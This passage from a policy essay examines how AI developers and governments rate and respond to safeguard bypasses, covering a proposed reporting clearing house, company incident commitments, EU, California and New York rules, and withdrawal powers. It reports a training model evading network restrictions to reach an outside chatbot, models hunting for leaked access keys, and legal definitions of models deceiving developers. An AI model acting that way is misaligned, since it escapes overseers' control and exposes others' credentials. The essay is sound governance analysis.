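For the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive reports about every developer's models. Suppose a researcher finds a wording that defeats four companies' models. If she submits it to one company's bounty programme, the NDA may prevent her from telling the other three. She would instead submit it once to the clearing house, where specialists would check whether the models' answers are accurate and grade the bypass against a common rubric. The clearing house would then notify all four companies and the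 relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to repair their models before she published. The participating companies would pay her bounty, and the clearing house would publish figures on how often each model fails, how badly, and how long repairs take.

The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the project is at an early stage and depends on whether the companies are willing to take part.

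The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, whereas a new classifier typically blocks most uses of a bypass and may miss variations. A clearing house would therefore have to define "repaired", perhaps as blocking 99% of a set of variations that the developer has never seen. It would also hold a collection of working bypasses for the most capable models in the world, which thieves would very much like to have. And if the companies paid for it, they might still have some influence over its ratings. (Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, already tests models for developers and governments, so it would be an obvious candidate for some of the work.)

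A clearing house would be better at judging consequence severity than argument severity. It could try a bypass on every company's models and see what attackers gain, but it couldn't tell which claims in a safety case the bypass had broken unless the developer shared them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal incident plan that determines how staff assess severity and whom they notify, but it doesn't give the severity levels. It commits OpenAI to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail, which is much of what a claim-based rating needs. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework doesn't explain what happens if a bypass raises the risk of a model that millions of people already use.

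In November 2026, OpenAI gave more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI promises to investigate any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. If employees disagree about disclosure, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees that decision. People inside the company make all these decisions.

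OpenAI also aims to publish safety incidents within six business days if no investigation is needed and within 12 if a minor one is, with no fixed deadline for complex cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It adopted this policy in response to models that misbehaved on their own, for instance by searching for other people's leaked access keys, and it isn't clear that a user bypassing a safeguard would count as an incident. OpenAI also wants companies to produce safety cases, which are structured safety documents, before continuing a major training run (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*), but these wouldn't necessarily cover the filters on a public product.

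In one incident at OpenAI, on September 20, a model in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at the alert three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody must first decide to give the order. A severity level agreed in advance could make that decision much faster.

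When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in June 2026, its main promises were to keep its main bypass-reporting channels staffed around the clock, notify the government of significant bypasses, and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them.

These promises leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. It decides which bypasses are "significant", and its promise of immediate countermeasures against the most severe class of bypass takes effect only when Anthropic itself has confirmed the severity. Anthropic's example of that class is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company would presumably do everything it could at that point, even without the promise. The commitment would be more useful if it applied to a bypass that could do such damage but hadn't yet.

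Neither company has named a severity level at which it must take a model offline, and Anthropic's draft scale doesn't require it to withdraw anything at any level. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But holding back a model is easier than withdrawing one that customers have built into their businesses. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) urged developers to prepare for problems that emerge after release, with responses up to and including an emergency shutdown.

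Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these decisions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announces that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could check whether OpenAI's staff rate failures consistently, if OpenAI lets them see the ratings.

### What the law requires

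The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines that start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A safeguard bypass that has led to none of these is not a serious incident.

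Even if a bypass is harmless, the code requires the developer to update its model report when the bypass materially undermines its explanation of why the risks are acceptable. The developer must finish the update within a reasonable time and give it to the EU's AI Office within five business days of finishing it. However, the developer initially decides whether the damage to its explanation is material.

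A periodic review might not catch a mistake in that decision. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has developers reassess their most capable models at least every six months, but makes an exception if a model's abilities, tendencies and uses haven't changed. A bypass can reveal a serious weakness even in a model that hasn't changed.

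California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
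- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If no one has been harmed, the definition covers only deception that a model carries out by itself, so it excludes a user's bypass. It also excludes many harmful bypasses, because a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs it step by step may not trigger the duty.

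Two other parts of SB 53 matter more for severity. The first bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that kept repeating a claim after a bypass had disproved it could be breaking the law. The second sets a different baseline from Anthropic's scale for cyber bypasses. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

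New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal bypass might well have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended definition appears to exclude bypasses that cause no harm.

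| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Does it cover a bypass that has done no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious incidents | Serious harm, disruption or a security breach | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code, model report | The explanation of acceptable risk no longer holds up | A reasonable time, then five business days | Yes, if it damages the explanation enough |
| SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No |
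| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | 72 hours | Apparently not |

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have required a report under any of the three incident rules. It could have required an update under the EU code, but Anthropic could have argued that the bypass reached only requests inside its safety margin, so the explanation still held. Anthropic would still have assigned the severity rating that the law depends on.

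OpenAI says its internal plan covers more types of incident than the law requires it to report. Its staff could therefore treat a bypass as an emergency even if the law doesn't require OpenAI to report it.

### Choosing a response

A developer that takes a bypass seriously can do several things at once. Each works against some attackers and inconveniences some legitimate users.

| Response | What it costs | When it fails |
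|---|---|---|
| Repair: train the model or classifier to resist the technique | Hours or days of work, and usually more false alarms | Attackers find a variation |
| Tighten: block a wider range of suspicious requests | Much more blocked legitimate work | The bypass makes harmful requests look entirely innocent |
| Limit access: serve only verified or approved users | Shuts out people who can't prove who they are, and takes time to set up | Attackers borrow or steal an approved account |
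| Withdraw: take the model offline | Everybody loses the model | People already have copies, or attackers switch to another model |

Anthropic combined the first two when it repaired Fable 5. It passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconveniences users less than a refusal would. This works only if Opus 4.8 can't do the dangerous task.

Limiting access can be very slow. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government wanted GPT-5.6 released in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer. A less drastic method is to keep the model public but reserve its most dangerous abilities for people whose identity the developer has checked. METR includes such checks in its template for models with advanced hacking abilities, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI runs access programmes of this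 kind for cyber defence and biology.

Suppose a product answers 10 million legitimate requests a day and the developer needs two weeks to repair a universal bypass. Suppose also that tightening the classifier would stop nine in ten uses of the bypass but block 1% of legitimate requests. Over the two weeks, users would lose 140 million answers if the developer withdrew the product and 1.4 million if it tightened the classifier.

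Righetti's central estimates imply that AI coaching would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If the bypass provides that coaching and the risk is proportional to time, two weeks of it would add about 0.033 percentage points. Tightening the classifier would leave a tenth of that added risk, about 1 in 30,000. At Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, withdrawing the product would save about 80 more lives on average than tightening the classifier. Most people would probably give up 139 million chatbot answers to save those lives, unless some of the answers were also saving lives.

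However, the number of lives saved is zero at one end of Righetti's range for the risk with AI coaching and more than 1,200 at the other. And if the bypass helped only with minor fraud, withdrawing the product would do far more harm than good. Whether to withdraw a model depends on consequence severity, so a high rating for argument severity should not be enough on its own to justify taking it offline. It is a reason to run new tests quickly and, in the meantime, to assume that the risk may be higher than stated in the safety case.

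### Should a government be able to withdraw a model?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if an evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk to the whole Union. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The United States has no law designed for this purpose, so the government had to use export controls against Fable 5.

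The main reason to give a government this power is that the developer bears most of the loss from withdrawing a model, while people outside the company bear most of the risk of leaving it online. A company that acts alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Officials may also have secret intelligence, unavailable to the company, that a particular group is trying to use a bypass. Governments already have this kind of power in other industries. After the failure at Forsmark, for example, the Swedish regulator kept two reactors shut.

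A proper law might also protect developers better than the present arrangement. After the suspension, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and asked for a "durable, transparent process". An official with suitable powers could, for example, order the company to block one kind of request while keeping the rest of the product available.

Opponents can point to the same episode. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the government's order prevented almost no harm and led to users worldwide losing a useful model for more than two weeks, including programmers who would have used it to fix their software. A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes, or give in to public alarm. The power would have no effect on downloaded copies of a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would fall hardest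 on the companies that keep control of their models and can repair them.

The power might also discourage reporting. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, which led to a shutdown. A researcher who admires a company's work may hesitate to report a bypass if she expects it to cause another shutdown, and a rival may report one for that reason. A company that finds a bypass itself would have a strong motive to fix it quietly.

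American proposals deal mainly with what happens before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about banning the most dangerous abilities. Such tests would catch some bypasses. But Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the crisis still came three days later. A government therefore also needs rules for handling weaknesses in models that are already public.

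*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to this. It proposes that American agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to test whether the safeguards match the level. The examiners would be well placed to rate a bypass within hours. But the framework doesn't give them the power to withdraw a model, and its hazard levels apply to models rather than to safeguard failures.

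A narrow power to order a model's withdrawal seems easier to justify than a broad one. A law could require the government to reproduce the bypass, try it on other companies' models and show that the likely harm exceeds a published limit before ordering a withdrawal. In an emergency, the government could act first and do these tests afterwards, but the order would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a court renewed it. The developer would know from the start what it had to show to have the order lifted. To avoid discouraging reports, the law could also give a developer that promptly disclosed a bypass of its own safeguards a fixed time to repair it before officials considered stronger action, unless an attack was already under way.
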